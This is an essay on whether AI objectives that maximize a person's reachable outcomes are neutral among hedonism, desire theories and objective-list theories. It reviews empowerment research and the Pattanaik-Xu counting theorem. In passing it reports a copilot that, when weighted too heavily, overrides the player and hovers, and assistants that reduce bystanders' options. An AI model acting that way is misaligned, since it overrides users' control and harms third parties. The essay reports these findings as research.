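# Is maximizing a person's reachable outcomes neutral among theories of well-being?

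## Counting options, theories of well-being and the meanings of neutrality

An AI system or public policy has an option-counting objective if it aims to maximize the number or amount of outcomes a person can reach. Economists and philosophers have long argued about how to compare the freedom that different sets of options give people. AI researchers have recently taken up a related idea because an assistant that serves many people cannot easily learn what would be good for each of them. It may seem not to need to if it works on how much each of them can bring about. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes an assistant that helps its user without assuming or inferring the user's goals. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) start from the hypothesis that a "completely goal-agnostic" approach could make an AI system both safe and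 useful.

Suppose Ana has just left school, and an assistant manages her money and applications. By tonight it must either spend all her savings on the deposit for a place at a music college or give up the place and keep the savings, which would let her take up any one of eleven other jobs and courses in the autumn. The assistant does not know whether Ana would be happiest at the college, whether she most wants to go there, or whether a musician's life is better than the alternatives. It gives up the place because paying the deposit would leave her one option and keeping the savings would leave her eleven. Has it avoided taking a view of what is good for Ana?

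The assistant's choice may not be neutral among theories of well-being, even though its calculation included no premise about happiness, desire or music. Suppose the music college would have given Ana the best life open to her. The assistant then gave up that life for a larger number of worse options. Anyone who thinks this was a reasonable choice to make on Ana's behalf seems to hold a view about what is good for her, if only that having many options is.

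### Options and reachable outcomes

An *option* is something a person could choose, together with the outcome it leads to. Sending off a form and becoming a student nurse is an option, but sending off the form is only part of one. An *option set*, which economists also call an opportunity set or a menu, is all the options open to a person at one time, of which she can choose only one. That restriction is important because Ana will live only one of the eleven lives open to her, so her options are not eleven goods in the way that eleven coins are.

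A *reachable outcome* is a state of the world that a person could bring about, with some probability, from her current situation. Ana might have a 90% chance of qualifying as a nurse if she tries and a 5% chance of qualifying as a pilot, and anyone counting her outcomes has to decide how to treat these probabilities. Heitzig and Potham treat a goal as the set of states of the world in which the person has what she was after, and measure her ability to attain it by the probability of reaching that set, discounted for delay.

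### Three theories of well-being

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is ultimately good *for* a person, rather than what is useful to her as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* separates it from moral value: giving money to charity may be morally good, but that leaves open whether it is good for the giver. The usual division of theories comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best", an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

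*Hedonism* is the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly for the person living it. Parfit doubts that pleasures as different as quenching a violent thirst and knowing that one's child is happy share a felt quality, so he uses a version on which an experience is pleasant to the degree that the person having it wants it. On either account of pleasure, things outside a person's experience can make her life go better or worse for her only by changing that experience.

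On a *desire theory*, a person's life goes well to the extent that what she desires comes about, whether or not she ever learns that it has. Without limits, this implies that if I meet a sick stranger, strongly hope for a cure and never hear of the stranger again, the cure makes my life go better. Parfit rejects this odd result and counts only desires about one's own life. The restricted theory still differs from hedonism. Suppose a woman strongly wants her friends not to deceive her, but they do it so skilfully that she never suspects, and her experience is the same as it would have been with honest friends. Her life has gone worse on the desire theory, but not on hedonism.

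Desire theorists also disagree about which desires count. The Stanford entry describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since infancy and can now stay a monk or work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener. He has no conception of the other two lives and chooses to stay. He has three options whichever desires count, but the best one may differ. If his *actual* desires count, staying is best for him. If his *idealized* desires count, meaning those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts (other than facts about what is good), gardening may be best.

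Desire theories also differ on whether to add up satisfied desires. Parfit imagines someone who injects you with a drug that gives no pleasure but leaves you each morning with an intense desire for another dose, which they always supply. A theory that sums satisfied desires implies that this person has done you a favour. Parfit finds that incredible and prefers a theory based on what you want for your life as a whole, which presumably does not include the addiction.

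*Objective-list theories* hold that some things are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. The good things Parfit suggests include knowledge, rational activity, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. The bad things include being deceived and losing one's liberty. This bears on Ana's assistant because a list theorist can put freedom itself on the list. An assistant that enlarges option sets for their own sake behaves much as if its designers held a list theory with freedom as the only entry.

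Any two of the three theories can rank the same two lives differently. Parfit borrows from John Rawls the example of a man who wants to spend his life counting the blades of grass in various lawns, even though he knows he could make great advances in a useful part of applied mathematics. If he would enjoy the mathematics somewhat more, hedonism ranks the mathematical life higher, and so does a list theory that includes knowledge or achievement. A desire theory ranks the life of counting higher, and idealizing his desires changes nothing, since he already knows the facts. If he would enjoy the counting more, hedonism also ranks that life higher, and only the list theory ranks the mathematical life higher.

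*Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against Parfit's division and proposes a more expansive classification. Parfit himself ends with a mixed view, on which what is good for someone is to have things like knowledge and love while strongly wanting them. His coarse division is still enough to test a claim of neutrality, because a measure that favours one of these three theories over another is not neutral, however many other theories there are.

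### What "neutral" can mean

Someone who calls the assistant's count neutral could be making any of three claims. The count may be *value-free*, meaning that one can compute it without judging which outcomes are good. It may be *value-neutral*, meaning that using it does not imply that one theory of well-being is better than its rivals. Or it may give an *agreed ranking*, meaning that every theory under consideration accepts how it ranks option sets.

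The philosopher Ian Carter distinguished value-free political concepts from value-neutral ones. Examples that van der Bijl (2019) takes from Carter in *Ethical detachment in defining freedom* show that a concept can have either property without the other. Hillel Steiner's definition of negative freedom uses no evaluative terms, so it is value-free, but Carter does not class it as neutral between ethical theories. Rawls's idea of justice as equal liberty is evaluative, but people whose ethical theories otherwise conflict can share it. Felix Oppenheim's concept of social freedom has both properties, though van der Bijl thinks it is neutral only to a small extent.

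Parfit points out that hedonism and desire theories, in the forms he discusses, are purely descriptive. They appeal to what people want and would want, not to facts about value. In principle, then, one could total the pleasant hours in a life and subtract the unpleasant ones without making any value judgment. But using the result to decide what to do for Ana would side completely with hedonism. A count of options can likewise involve no value judgments and still be completely partisan when used to make decisions. It is easy to mistake such a count for a neutral guide because its arithmetic so visibly contains no values.

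A count can also be neutral among theories of well-being without being value-free. If we remove from Ana's option set a month of agony that she does not want and would gain nothing from, we are judging the month bad, so the count is no longer value-free. But hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists would all remove it, so the judgment favours none of them.

An agreed ranking must meet a stricter requirement than neutrality. If the assistant ranked Ana's two option sets by tossing a coin, it would favour no theory of well-being, but the result would have no basis in any of them. An agreed ranking places option set A at least as high as option set B only if having A is at least as good for the person as having B according to each of hedonism, the desire theory and the list theory. Where the theories conflict, it leaves the pair unranked. Counting options, by contrast, ranks every pair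 of finite sets, because either one set has more members or they tie.

Counting options produces ties that the competing theories of well-being all reject. Suppose one option set contains only a life in which the grass-counter counts grass, and another contains only a life in which he does mathematics. Each set has one member, so the count ranks them equally. The hedonist, the desire theorist and the list theorist disagree about which life is better for him, but each holds that one of them is. A plain count therefore cannot be an agreed ranking of all option sets. It might be one for a narrower class, such as cases where one set contains everything in the other and something more. That is harder to settle than it looks, because the three theories assess lives, and most of the lives in an option set will never be lived. Ranking sets requires a further premise, either about what the person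 will choose or about the value of having the choice.

Theories of well-being can agree on a ranking for different reasons. Taylor (2015), in *The markers of wellbeing*, uses this to propose a way for governments to measure well-being without choosing a theory. A marker is something that each mainstream theory recognizes as part of well-being, or as reliably producing or indicating it. Health is Taylor's example. Many list theorists count it as good in itself, a hedonist can value it because healthy people tend to be happier, and a desire theorist can value it because illness frustrates so many desires. Having options may also be a marker. But Taylor requires only that a marker be accurate most of the time, which may be enough for a national survey. An assistant that maximizes a marker relies on it far more heavily, and may end up in exactly the cases where the marker no longer tracks well-being.

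Hersch is less hopeful in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, which holds that any account meant to guide policy without a theory of well-being must really be about well-being, give useful guidance, and not rely on a substantive theory. Hersch finds that each existing attempt fails at least one of these demands. A count of options does well on guidance and can be computed without a theory of well-being, but it may not be about well-being at all. One can answer this doubt by adding a premise, as Heitzig and Potham did in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), where they call power, understood as the ability to pursue diverse goals, essential for well-being. That premise may well be true, but it is the kind of claim about well-being that the count was supposed to make unnecessary, and we would have to check whether each theory can accept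 it.

Neutrality is also always neutrality about something. Garnett (2016), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, adapts a formula on which a state's action is neutral, for given citizens and a given set of disputes, if it does not treat those citizens differently on the basis of those disputes. The same action can therefore be neutral about some disputes and not others. According to van der Bijl, Carter thinks neutrality towards every conceivable ethical view is impossible. For Ana's assistant, the relevant dispute is between hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. A measure might be neutral in that dispute and still be unfair to someone who thinks the best life is one of obedience, with as few alternatives as possible. Heitzig and Potham use the word more narrowly. Their "Neutrality" axiom requires that a person's power depend on how attainable her various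 goals are and not on which goals they are. A hedonist could object to this neutrality among goals, since some of the goals would make her miserable.

Why people want neutrality is a separate question from whether a measure is neutral. Garnett lists five reasons that liberals give: the state may be mistaken about value; beliefs about value are not knowledge unless people can challenge them; everyone gains from experiments in living; acting on one's own values is part of a flourishing life; and it is wrong to force on others what they reasonably reject. The reason from flourishing sounds much like an item on an objective list. Yet someone moved by it could still adopt a measure that favours no theory, just as a referee may be fair because she loves the game. Carter makes a similar point by distinguishing neutrality from complete independence of values. So the fact that the designers of Ana's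 assistant care about autonomy does not prove that the count is biased, and modesty about their own judgment would not prove it neutral, even if that were their only motive.

The count of eleven options for Ana depended on several unstated decisions that anyone who counts options has to make. Nursing jobs at two hospitals might be one option or two. All options might count equally, or some might count for more, in which case the weights must come from somebody's preferences or judgments. Eleven clerical jobs might count for as much as eleven jobs spread across clerical work, nursing and carpentry, or for less. A job that no one could want, or that would ruin Ana's health, might count like any other or not at all. An option might count even if she lacks the train fare or the grades for it, or has never heard of it.

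## How AI objectives measure what a person can reach

The oldest option-counting objective in AI research is *empowerment*, the maximum information that an agent's actions can carry about later states of the world. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed it as an objective that animals and robots might pursue for themselves. They noticed that sugar around a bacterium, rank in a group of chimpanzees and money in a bank account are useful in much the same way, because each gives whoever has it more possibilities. They also drew on the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players learned to value mobility, the number of moves open to them.

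A count of moves is still a poor measure, because different moves can have the same result and the same move can have different results. Klyubin and colleagues therefore borrowed from the theory of communication. They treated an action as a signal that the agent sends into the world, and a later state as the signal that comes out. The *mutual information* between the two, in bits, is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

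A is a sequence of n actions and S is the state n steps later. H(S), the entropy of S, is the uncertainty about the later state for someone who does not know what the agent will do. H(S | A) is the uncertainty left for someone who does know. The difference depends on how often the agent takes each sequence of actions, so empowerment is the largest value that any pattern of choices would give:

Empowerment = max I(A; S)

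Suppose Ana can have any one of her eleven jobs and courses for certain by choosing it. Her choice then determines the outcome, so H(S | A) is zero and the information equals H(S). This is greatest when all eleven outcomes are equally likely, which gives log₂ 11, or about 3.46 bits. In general, k certain outcomes give log₂ k bits, so one outcome gives 0 bits, two give 1 and four give 2. Because log₂ k rises with k, empowerment ranks sets of certain outcomes exactly as a count does. The calculation uses equal likelihoods because they maximize the information, not because Ana is predicted to choose that way, so empowerment in this form needs neither a list of her goals nor a model of her behaviour.

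Measuring empowerment does require a description of states. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand has a different result from turning it with the right, since the same page is visible at the end but the two movements feel different. They answer that outcomes differ if the agent's own sensors can distinguish them. In their experiments, an agent moved around a grid with a signal source at its centre, and an evolutionary search looked for the sensor, with at most 20 readings, that gave the agent the most empowerment over four steps. At the source, the best sensor gave 4.322 bits, which is log₂ 20. They then fixed a sensor with 16 readings and let the agent's movements evolve instead. Near the source, the result was 4.000 bits, which is log₂ 16. Longer jumps brought the agent up to 4 bits from every starting place they tried, but never above it, because the limit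 came from the number of sensor readings rather than the number of places the agent could reach.

The measure does not depend on whether a possibility is good. An agent that lives in the dark has more empowerment if it can make a flash that it can see, and Klyubin and colleagues point out that this holds whether or not the flash is useful. The introduction *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes the quantity as how much an agent can "reliably and perceptibly influence the world".

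### From an agent's own control to a person's

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, gave an assistant the aim of raising someone else's empowerment. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and comes to favour the ones that earn more reward. The reward was

R = R_original + c × E_human

E_human is the person's empowerment, R_original covers matters unrelated to the person's particular goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the balance between them. The paper illustrates the idea with a person facing four closed doors. One is too small for her, and two of the others lead to the same place. An assistant that guesses her destination may open the wrong door. An assistant that raises her empowerment opens one door to each place she could get to, since opening the rest would not raise her empowerment further. It does this "without information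 about their goal".

Du and colleagues first tested a simulated person on a board, surrounded by blocks that only the assistant could move. They estimated empowerment by sampling 1,000 possible futures and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct arrangements of person and blocks. Counting arrangements was a choice about which states to distinguish, since two futures with the person on the same square count as different if a block has moved. With the person trapped at the centre, the empowering assistant got the person to the goal in every trial, in 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that inferred the goal from the person's moves also succeeded every time when it had two candidate goals and one was right, and it took only 2.57 steps. But its success rate fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from its list, and to 50% when every square was a candidate. It failed by putting a block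 on the true goal, after which the person waited beside the block and gave no further clue. The empowering assistant avoided this serious failure because it ignored goals, though it took longer when the goal was easy to guess.

Estimating empowerment this way was too slow for real people playing in real time, so Du and colleagues used the spread of the states reached instead. The assistant simulates a few random futures and computes the variance of where they end. A set with fewer outcomes can have a higher variance. Two landing places at 0 and 10 on a line have a variance of 25, while eleven places evenly spaced from 0 to 10 have a variance of only 10. Using variance therefore requires a judgment about how far apart outcomes are. Variance also rises if the world merely becomes more random, which is why Du and colleagues had to assume that noise is much the same everywhere.

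Du and colleagues tested the substitute on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. An automatic copilot could override the player's controls. Each person played 50 rounds with a copilot trained with the variance bonus and 50 with one trained without it. The landing rate was 33% with the bonus and 17% without. Both copilots also earned reward for landing at the target, though neither could see where it was, so the study tested the bonus as an addition to a known task and not as a complete objective. Players agreed more strongly that the bonus copilot made parts of the game easier. They also rated their control over the lander higher with it, 4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but that difference was not statistically significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. When they set c too high, the copilot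 overrode the player and hovered, which kept more landing sites open than landing would.

### Measuring what the person's actions actually change

Empowerment is a maximum over everything a person might do. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced it with *effective empowerment*, which uses what the person does do:

E = expected value of Σ γᵗ × I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

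The sum runs over time steps t. In each term, sₜ is the current state, aₜ is the person's action, and s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The formula has no maximum over actions because the person's action follows their own habits of choice.

A person who always does the same thing in a given situation has an effective empowerment of zero there, however many alternatives are open, because an action can carry no more information than there was uncertainty about it. If the monk could leave to be a cook or a gardener but always stays, those two lives would add nothing to his score. Myers and colleagues regard this dependence on behaviour as an advantage. They write that their method empowers people to reach "the desired states, not all states", and that it learns features of the states a person "may want to reach". The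 method does not infer a reward function, but what a person wants still affects the calculation through what she does.

To estimate the quantity, Myers and colleagues train a neural network on recorded play to recognize which later state followed from which earlier one, both with and without the person's action as an input. If including the action improves the prediction, the action affected what happened, and the size of the improvement becomes the assistant's reward. The assistant must be able to observe the person's actions, which they list as a limitation.

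They also proved a link between effective empowerment and getting what one wants. For a sufficiently long horizon,

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

where J is the average reward the person obtains, β is how reliably she chooses better actions over worse ones, and e is the mathematical constant. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a certain level of average reward. But the average is over many possible reward functions, and the proof assumes that these are spread uniformly over the states, so that no state is more likely than another to be what people want. It also assumes that every state is reachable in the long run. The result holds for a population with evenly scattered desires, and it guarantees nothing to a particular person who wants one unusual thing.

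In all the experiments, a program played the human. On the board with blocks, the new method matched that of Du and colleagues when there were two blocks and did much better with more, where the older method did worse than random moves. Myers and colleagues then tested their method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In a cramped kitchen, the team scored 91.3 with their assistant, 69.3 with one that moved at random, 39.2 with one that inferred rewards, and 5.1 with one that used the older empowerment method. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the team scored 8.4 with their assistant and 6.0 with random moves, and in a third layout it scored 72.0 and 59.4. The gain over random moves is a fairer measure of the method than the gain over competing methods, which often did no better than random moves.

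Myers and colleagues note that maximizing empowerment can conflict with what a person is trying to do. Having a child, for example, limits where a family can go on holiday, but people wouldn't want an assistant to discourage them from having children for that reason. Ana's deposit likewise reduces the outcomes she can reach while serving what she is trying to do.

### Leaving the unpredictable choices to the user

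In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied effective empowerment to language models that complete a programmer's code. The assistant proposes text, and the programmer accepts or rejects it and continues typing. Much code is routine, and writing a routine line gives the programmer little influence over what comes next in the program. The assistant should write those lines and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

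To find that point, they cut an existing program at a random place and ask a language model how likely the actual continuation is. They then take the longest stretch for which

−log₂ p(next i tokens | text so far) < η

A language model processes text as tokens, which are fragments of words and symbols. The designers choose a threshold, η, and train the assistant to produce a stretch of tokens that meets it and then stop. The stretch must have a probability above about 80% when η = 0.32, but only above 1 in 16 when η = 4.

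The next token cannot carry more information about the future text than there is uncertainty about the token itself, so predictable text must have low effective empowerment. Unpredictable text can also have low effective empowerment. For example, an arbitrary variable name is hard to predict but may make no difference to anything later. The method therefore reliably identifies some unimportant text, but leaves the programmer with a mixture of real and trivial decisions.

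The claim that such an assistant works without the user's goals is true of its training rule in the sense that no variable stands for a goal. But the rule relies on a language model's estimate of what people usually write next, which is a model of behaviour. In the experiments, the assistant's standing instructions also told it to try to infer what the human wanted the next piece of code to be.

The first test of the method used a language model as the programmer, on 554 competition problems. With Gemma-3-27B as the programmer and a small Llama model as the assistant, the pair solved 17.6% of the problems, compared with 7.0% when Gemma worked with the best of the other assistants. With a larger Llama model as the programmer, the figures were 28.2% and 17.0%.

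Then 18 people each worked on one of two problems, for 25 minutes alone and for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant had the new training, with the looser threshold of η = 4, and the other was the untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which. Of the participants, 78% said they would more enjoy using the trained assistant. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, against 6.18% for the other, and afterwards deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted. The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, so people accepted roughly 17 suggestions from it and 21 from the other. The study did not measure whether participants had more options as a result.

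The same is true of the earlier experiments. Researchers designed these objectives not to use people's goals, then judged them by whether people landed on the target, scored points or liked the assistant. These are sensible ways to test a product, but the evidence they give is that option-counting helps people get what they want, which a desire theorist will find more persuasive than a hedonist or a list theorist will.

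### Counting the goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham object that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals, which they consider a key part of having power. Their own metric uses a set of *possible* goals, and the AI system "neither knows nor forms beliefs about the *actual* goals of the humans". Each possible goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which Ana is a nurse. A condition called Coverage requires every state to belong to at least one goal.

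For each possible goal the system computes a *goal-attainment capability*, C. If Ana is already in one of the goal's states, C is 1. If the world has come to an end point outside the goal, C is 0. Otherwise

C(now) = γ × expected value of C(next state)

where γ is slightly below 1. C is thus a probability discounted for delay, and it comes from a model of what she would do *if* she had that goal, which need not be the best thing she could do. Heitzig and Potham give six axioms for C, but these fix only its general shape, and they say openly that they then chose the simplest formula as a practical matter.

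Her individual power combines the capabilities for all the possible goals:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from seven axioms. Four of them make power a sum with one term per goal:

- *Neutrality*: it makes no difference which goals are the attainable ones.
- *Monotonicity and continuity*: power rises whenever the capability for any goal rises, and small changes in capability never make it jump.
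- *Independence*: if a goal is equally attainable in two situations, it makes no difference to which of them gives more power.
- *Unreachable Goal Invariance*: adding a goal that the person has no chance of attaining changes nothing.

Monotonicity means that a better chance of getting something nobody wants still adds power. Independence means that a goal adds the same amount to the sum whether or not the person's other goals resemble it. Economists used similar premises to derive a measure that simply counts options.

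The other three axioms determine the form of each term and of the overall measure. *Reliability Preference* requires power to rise when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so chances of 70% and 30% give more power than two chances of 50%. *Delay Invariance* requires the ranking of situations to stay the same if every capability shrinks by the same factor. Together with the earlier axioms, it forces each term to be a power of C, with an exponent above 1. *Composition Additivity* requires power to add up across areas of life that do not affect each other. If Ana can choose among eleven jobs and, independently, among four flats, she has 44 combinations, and her total power must be her power over jobs plus her power over flats. Only a logarithm meets this requirement, since log₂ 44 = log₂ 11 + log₂ 4.

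The effect of ζ is easiest to see with ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, and with delay and any goals outside the choice left aside. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a capability of 1 for each, and

I = log₂ (1² + 1²) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit

Now let her choose instead between two coin tosses, with a different outcome for each side of each coin. There are four outcomes, and she can give any of them a chance of one half:

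I = log₂ (4 × (½)²) = log₂ 1 = 0 bits

That is what she would have with a single certain outcome and no choice. Her empowerment, however, is still 1 bit, as it was with the certain outcomes, because the final state always reveals which coin she tossed. Empowerment measures how much difference her choice makes, while Heitzig and Potham's metric measures how dependably she can get particular things. They prove that their metric is never lower than empowerment if each outcome is its own goal, the person is perfectly rational and ζ is 1.

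The axioms require ζ to exceed 1 but don't fix its value. The argument for 2 is mathematical symmetry. When a person can bring about any of k outcomes for certain, her power is log₂ k. When chance picks among the k outcomes whatever she does, it seems natural to give her the opposite score, −log₂ k, and only ζ = 2 does so. But the choice of ζ can change what the assistant does. Suppose the music college would be certain for Ana if she paid the deposit, while each of her eleven alternatives had only a 30% chance of working out. With ζ = 2, the eleven give log₂ (11 × 0.09), just below 0 bits, and the college gives exactly 0, so the assistant pays the deposit. With ζ = 1.5, which the axioms also permit, the eleven give about 0.85 bits and the assistant keeps the savings. (Coverage would add a goal for being out of work, but if Ana could bring that about either way, by Independence it would not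 affect the order.) Heitzig and Potham call ζ a normative parameter, along with the discount rates and three others that govern how power adds up across people, time and risk.

For several people, the system combines their individual powers into

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

with one term per person. A larger ξ (xi) protects the least powerful more strongly. With ξ = 1 and two people who have 1 bit each, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them falls to 0 bits, that person's term alone is 1, so no gain to the other can make up for the loss. An objective that serves a single user has no such protection, and Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, found that assistants reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96% of generated board worlds, depending on the conditions. Heitzig and Potham then combine P over future times and over uncertain futures, so that the system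 dislikes unsteady or risky power. The system favours actions with higher long-term power without always choosing the highest, because they expect the metric to "almost certainly miss" some important aspects of power.

The result also depends on how the system models people's behaviour. Heitzig and Potham (2025) have the system assume that people act partly from habit and social norms and partly by imperfect calculation. People make more mistakes when they have more options, so the metric can favour fewer options where empowerment would always favour more. Because future power also counts, giving someone the means to harm herself can lower the total. The system also assumes that people expect it to do the worst its commitments allow. Heitzig and Potham say they included this assumption to give the system a reason to make commitments, not for realism. A person's measured power can therefore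 depend partly on assumptions that the designers chose for their effect on the system.

A test of the 2025 version used a small simulated world in which a locked door stood between a person and her goal. Any open square could be the goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without any information about which square the person wanted. Her goal was behind the door, so making more squares reachable also made her goal reachable. The experiment shows that the objective can produce a fairly long chain of helpful actions, but it did not include a case like Ana's, in which going to the one place worth reaching makes all the others unreachable.

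Someone still has to supply the set of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving it from language models, which would mean using statistics about what people in general pursue instead of data about the individual. They acknowledge that the set can distort the result, by mistake or manipulation, if it includes many more variations of some goals than of others. For example, if it lists nursing separately for each hospital but music only once, nursing counts for more. As a remedy, an appendix to the 2026 paper considers treating every state as a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a list. The 2025 paper had rejected that idea for complex environments because such goals are too specific and behave badly when someone describes the world in finer detail.

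## Why treating all options alike leads to counting them

Someone can end up counting options without having decided to. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) proposes three premises about freedom, none of which involves a number larger than two, and proves that anyone who accepts all three must rank option sets by how many options they contain.

The theorem concerns sets of one or more options drawn from a finite collection, such as all the jobs and courses that a school-leaver might take up, and the person gets whichever one she picks. For two option sets A and B, write A ≽ B if A offers at least as much freedom of choice as B, A ≻ B if it offers more, and A ∼ B if the two offer the same amount. The ranking must be transitive: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The three axioms are:

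- *No-choice indifference*: any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom. In symbols, {x} ∼ {y}.
- *Monotonicity*: two options offer more freedom than one of them alone. If x and y are different, {x, y} ≻ {x}.
- *Independence*: adding the same new option to two sets does not change their order, and neither does removing it again. If x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}, where ∪ joins two sets into one.

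According to van Hees (2004) in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, the reason for no-choice indifference is that someone with only one option has no real choice, and one such situation offers no more choice than another. Monotonicity seems plausible because a second option widens what the person can do. Independence treats each option's contribution as separate from the other options in the set. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden had introduced a version of no-choice indifference in 1982, but Pattanaik and Xu did not know of it.

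### The proof

Take four lives: nursing, teaching, carpentry and music. The axioms imply that nursing and teaching together offer exactly as much freedom as carpentry and music together:

1. {nursing} ∼ {carpentry}, by no-choice indifference.
2. {nursing, teaching} ∼ {carpentry, teaching}, by adding teaching to both sides.
3. {teaching} ∼ {music}, by no-choice indifference.
4. {carpentry, teaching} ∼ {carpentry, music}, by adding carpentry to both sides.
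5. {nursing, teaching} ∼ {carpentry, music}, from lines 2 and 4 by transitivity.

The argument didn't depend on any facts about nursing or music, so any two pairs tie. Three options also beat any pair. Monotonicity gives {nursing, teaching} ≻ {nursing}. Independence works in both directions, so it preserves strict differences as well as ties, and adding carpentry to both sides gives {nursing, teaching, carpentry} ≻ {nursing, carpentry}. Since {nursing, carpentry} ties with every other pair, the three options beat those pairs too.

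Ana's case needs only two steps. The music college alone offers as much freedom as nursing alone, and nursing and teaching together offer more than nursing alone. Any two of her eleven alternatives therefore offer more freedom than the college.

The general proof has two parts. The first shows that *sets of the same size tie*. Single options tie by no-choice indifference. Now suppose that all sets of n options tie, and let A and B have n + 1 options each. If A and B share an option, removing it leaves two sets of n options, which tie by assumption, and putting it back preserves the tie. If A and B share nothing, let A′ be A with one option swapped for one from B. A′ shares an option with B and, because A has at least two options, it also shares one with A. A′ therefore ties with both by the argument just given, so A and B tie by transitivity. Since the result holds for sets of one option,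 it also holds for sets of two, then three, and so on.

The proof that *the larger set wins* starts by showing that adding a new option y to any set A increases freedom. For any x in A, monotonicity gives {x, y} ≻ {x}. Adding the other members of A to both sides, one at a time, preserves this ranking, so A ∪ {y} ≻ A. Now suppose A has more options than B, and let F be a subset of A with as many options as B. F ties with B because they are the same size, and adding the rest of A's options to F increases freedom at every step, so A ≻ B.

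Counting satisfies all three axioms, because every single-option set scores 1, two is more than one, and adding 1 to two numbers doesn't change their order. The cardinality ranking is therefore the only ranking that satisfies them.

*Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2004) points out that we don't need to assume that every two sets are comparable, because this follows from transitivity and the axioms. An agreed ranking leaves a pair of sets unranked when the theories of well-being conflict, so anyone who wants such a ranking must reject at least one axiom.

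Pattanaik and Xu did not recommend counting, which they called a "naive principle". According to van Hees, they saw their theorem as a sort of impossibility result, showing that at least one attractive premise is mistaken. They suspected that the mistaken premise was independence, because adding a red car as an option seems to increase freedom more when the only other option is a train than when it is a blue car. The economist Amartya Sen instead blamed the omission of preferences from the axioms, which is most striking when the options are bad.

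### Which axiom does the work

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened the axioms one at a time to find the source of the result. Monotonicity requires that adding a second option increase freedom even when that option is worthless, so Foster replaced it with the milder requirement that adding a second option never *reduces* freedom, or {x, y} ≽ {x}. This change allows only one new ranking, the *trivial ranking*, on which all option sets offer equal freedom.

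The reason is that all pairs still tie with each other, and so do all single options. If any pair offers more freedom than one of its members, then every pair offers more than every single option, and the original proof still works. Otherwise, pairs tie with single options. Adding a new option to both sides then makes sets of three tie with pairs, and repeating this step makes all sets tie. Monotonicity also fixes the direction of the ranking. If we replace it with only the assumption that sets of one and two options are comparable, the other two axioms also allow the reverse of counting, where fewer options always mean more freedom.

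Foster then kept only half of independence. If A ≽ B, adding a new option to both sets must preserve that ranking, but removing a shared option need not. The removal half is harder to defend. Suppose A offers more freedom than B, and we add to both an option that is better than everything in either. It could be reasonable to judge the enlarged sets equal, but full independence would then require A and B to be equal too.

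With both axioms weakened, the only rankings left are counts that stop at a ceiling k. The score of a set is the number of its options or k, whichever is smaller. If k is 3, Ana's eleven options offer only as much freedom as any three of them, but still more than the college. If k is 1, the ranking is the trivial one, and if k is the number of all possible options, it is the full count. No other rankings are possible because sets of the same size still tie and the score can't rise again once it has levelled off. Sets of the same size still tie because that part of the proof requires only adding options to sets already known to tie. The score can't rise again because if sets of k and k + 1 options tie, adding one more to each makes sets of k + 1 and k + 2 tie, and so on.

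Even under these weaker versions, one excellent option can beat two mediocre ones only if we drop no-choice indifference. Giving every option a positive weight and comparing totals satisfies monotonicity and independence in full, since a second option always adds something and a shared option adds the same amount to both sides. If music has a weight of 12 and each of Ana's eleven alternatives has a weight of 1, the college has the higher total, 12 to 11. So the other two axioms alone allow the opposite decision about Ana's savings.

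Weighted totals can also be derived from axioms. *Ranking Sets of Objects* describes a derivation by Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy from two premises. The first is that a set always offers more freedom than any smaller set contained in it. The second is that redistributing a limited stock of options among people cannot give everyone more freedom.

Foster concludes that no-choice indifference is the key axiom. I think this is right only if we accept the adding half of independence, which Foster regards as unobjectionable. Pattanaik and Xu's worry about cars and trains applies to that half, because it concerns what happens when we add an option. Without the adding half, the remaining axioms would still rank any pair of options above any single option, but they would not settle how sets of two or more options compare with one another. No-choice indifference makes it irrelevant which option a person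 has when she has only one, and independence makes it irrelevant which other options an added one joins, so together they leave little to measure except the number of options.

### One terrible option and one splendid one

Suppose the only life open to Ana is a splendid one as a musician, and the only life open to Ben is a job that will ruin his health. The axiom of no-choice indifference implies that Ana and Ben have equal freedom of choice, but not that they are equally well off.

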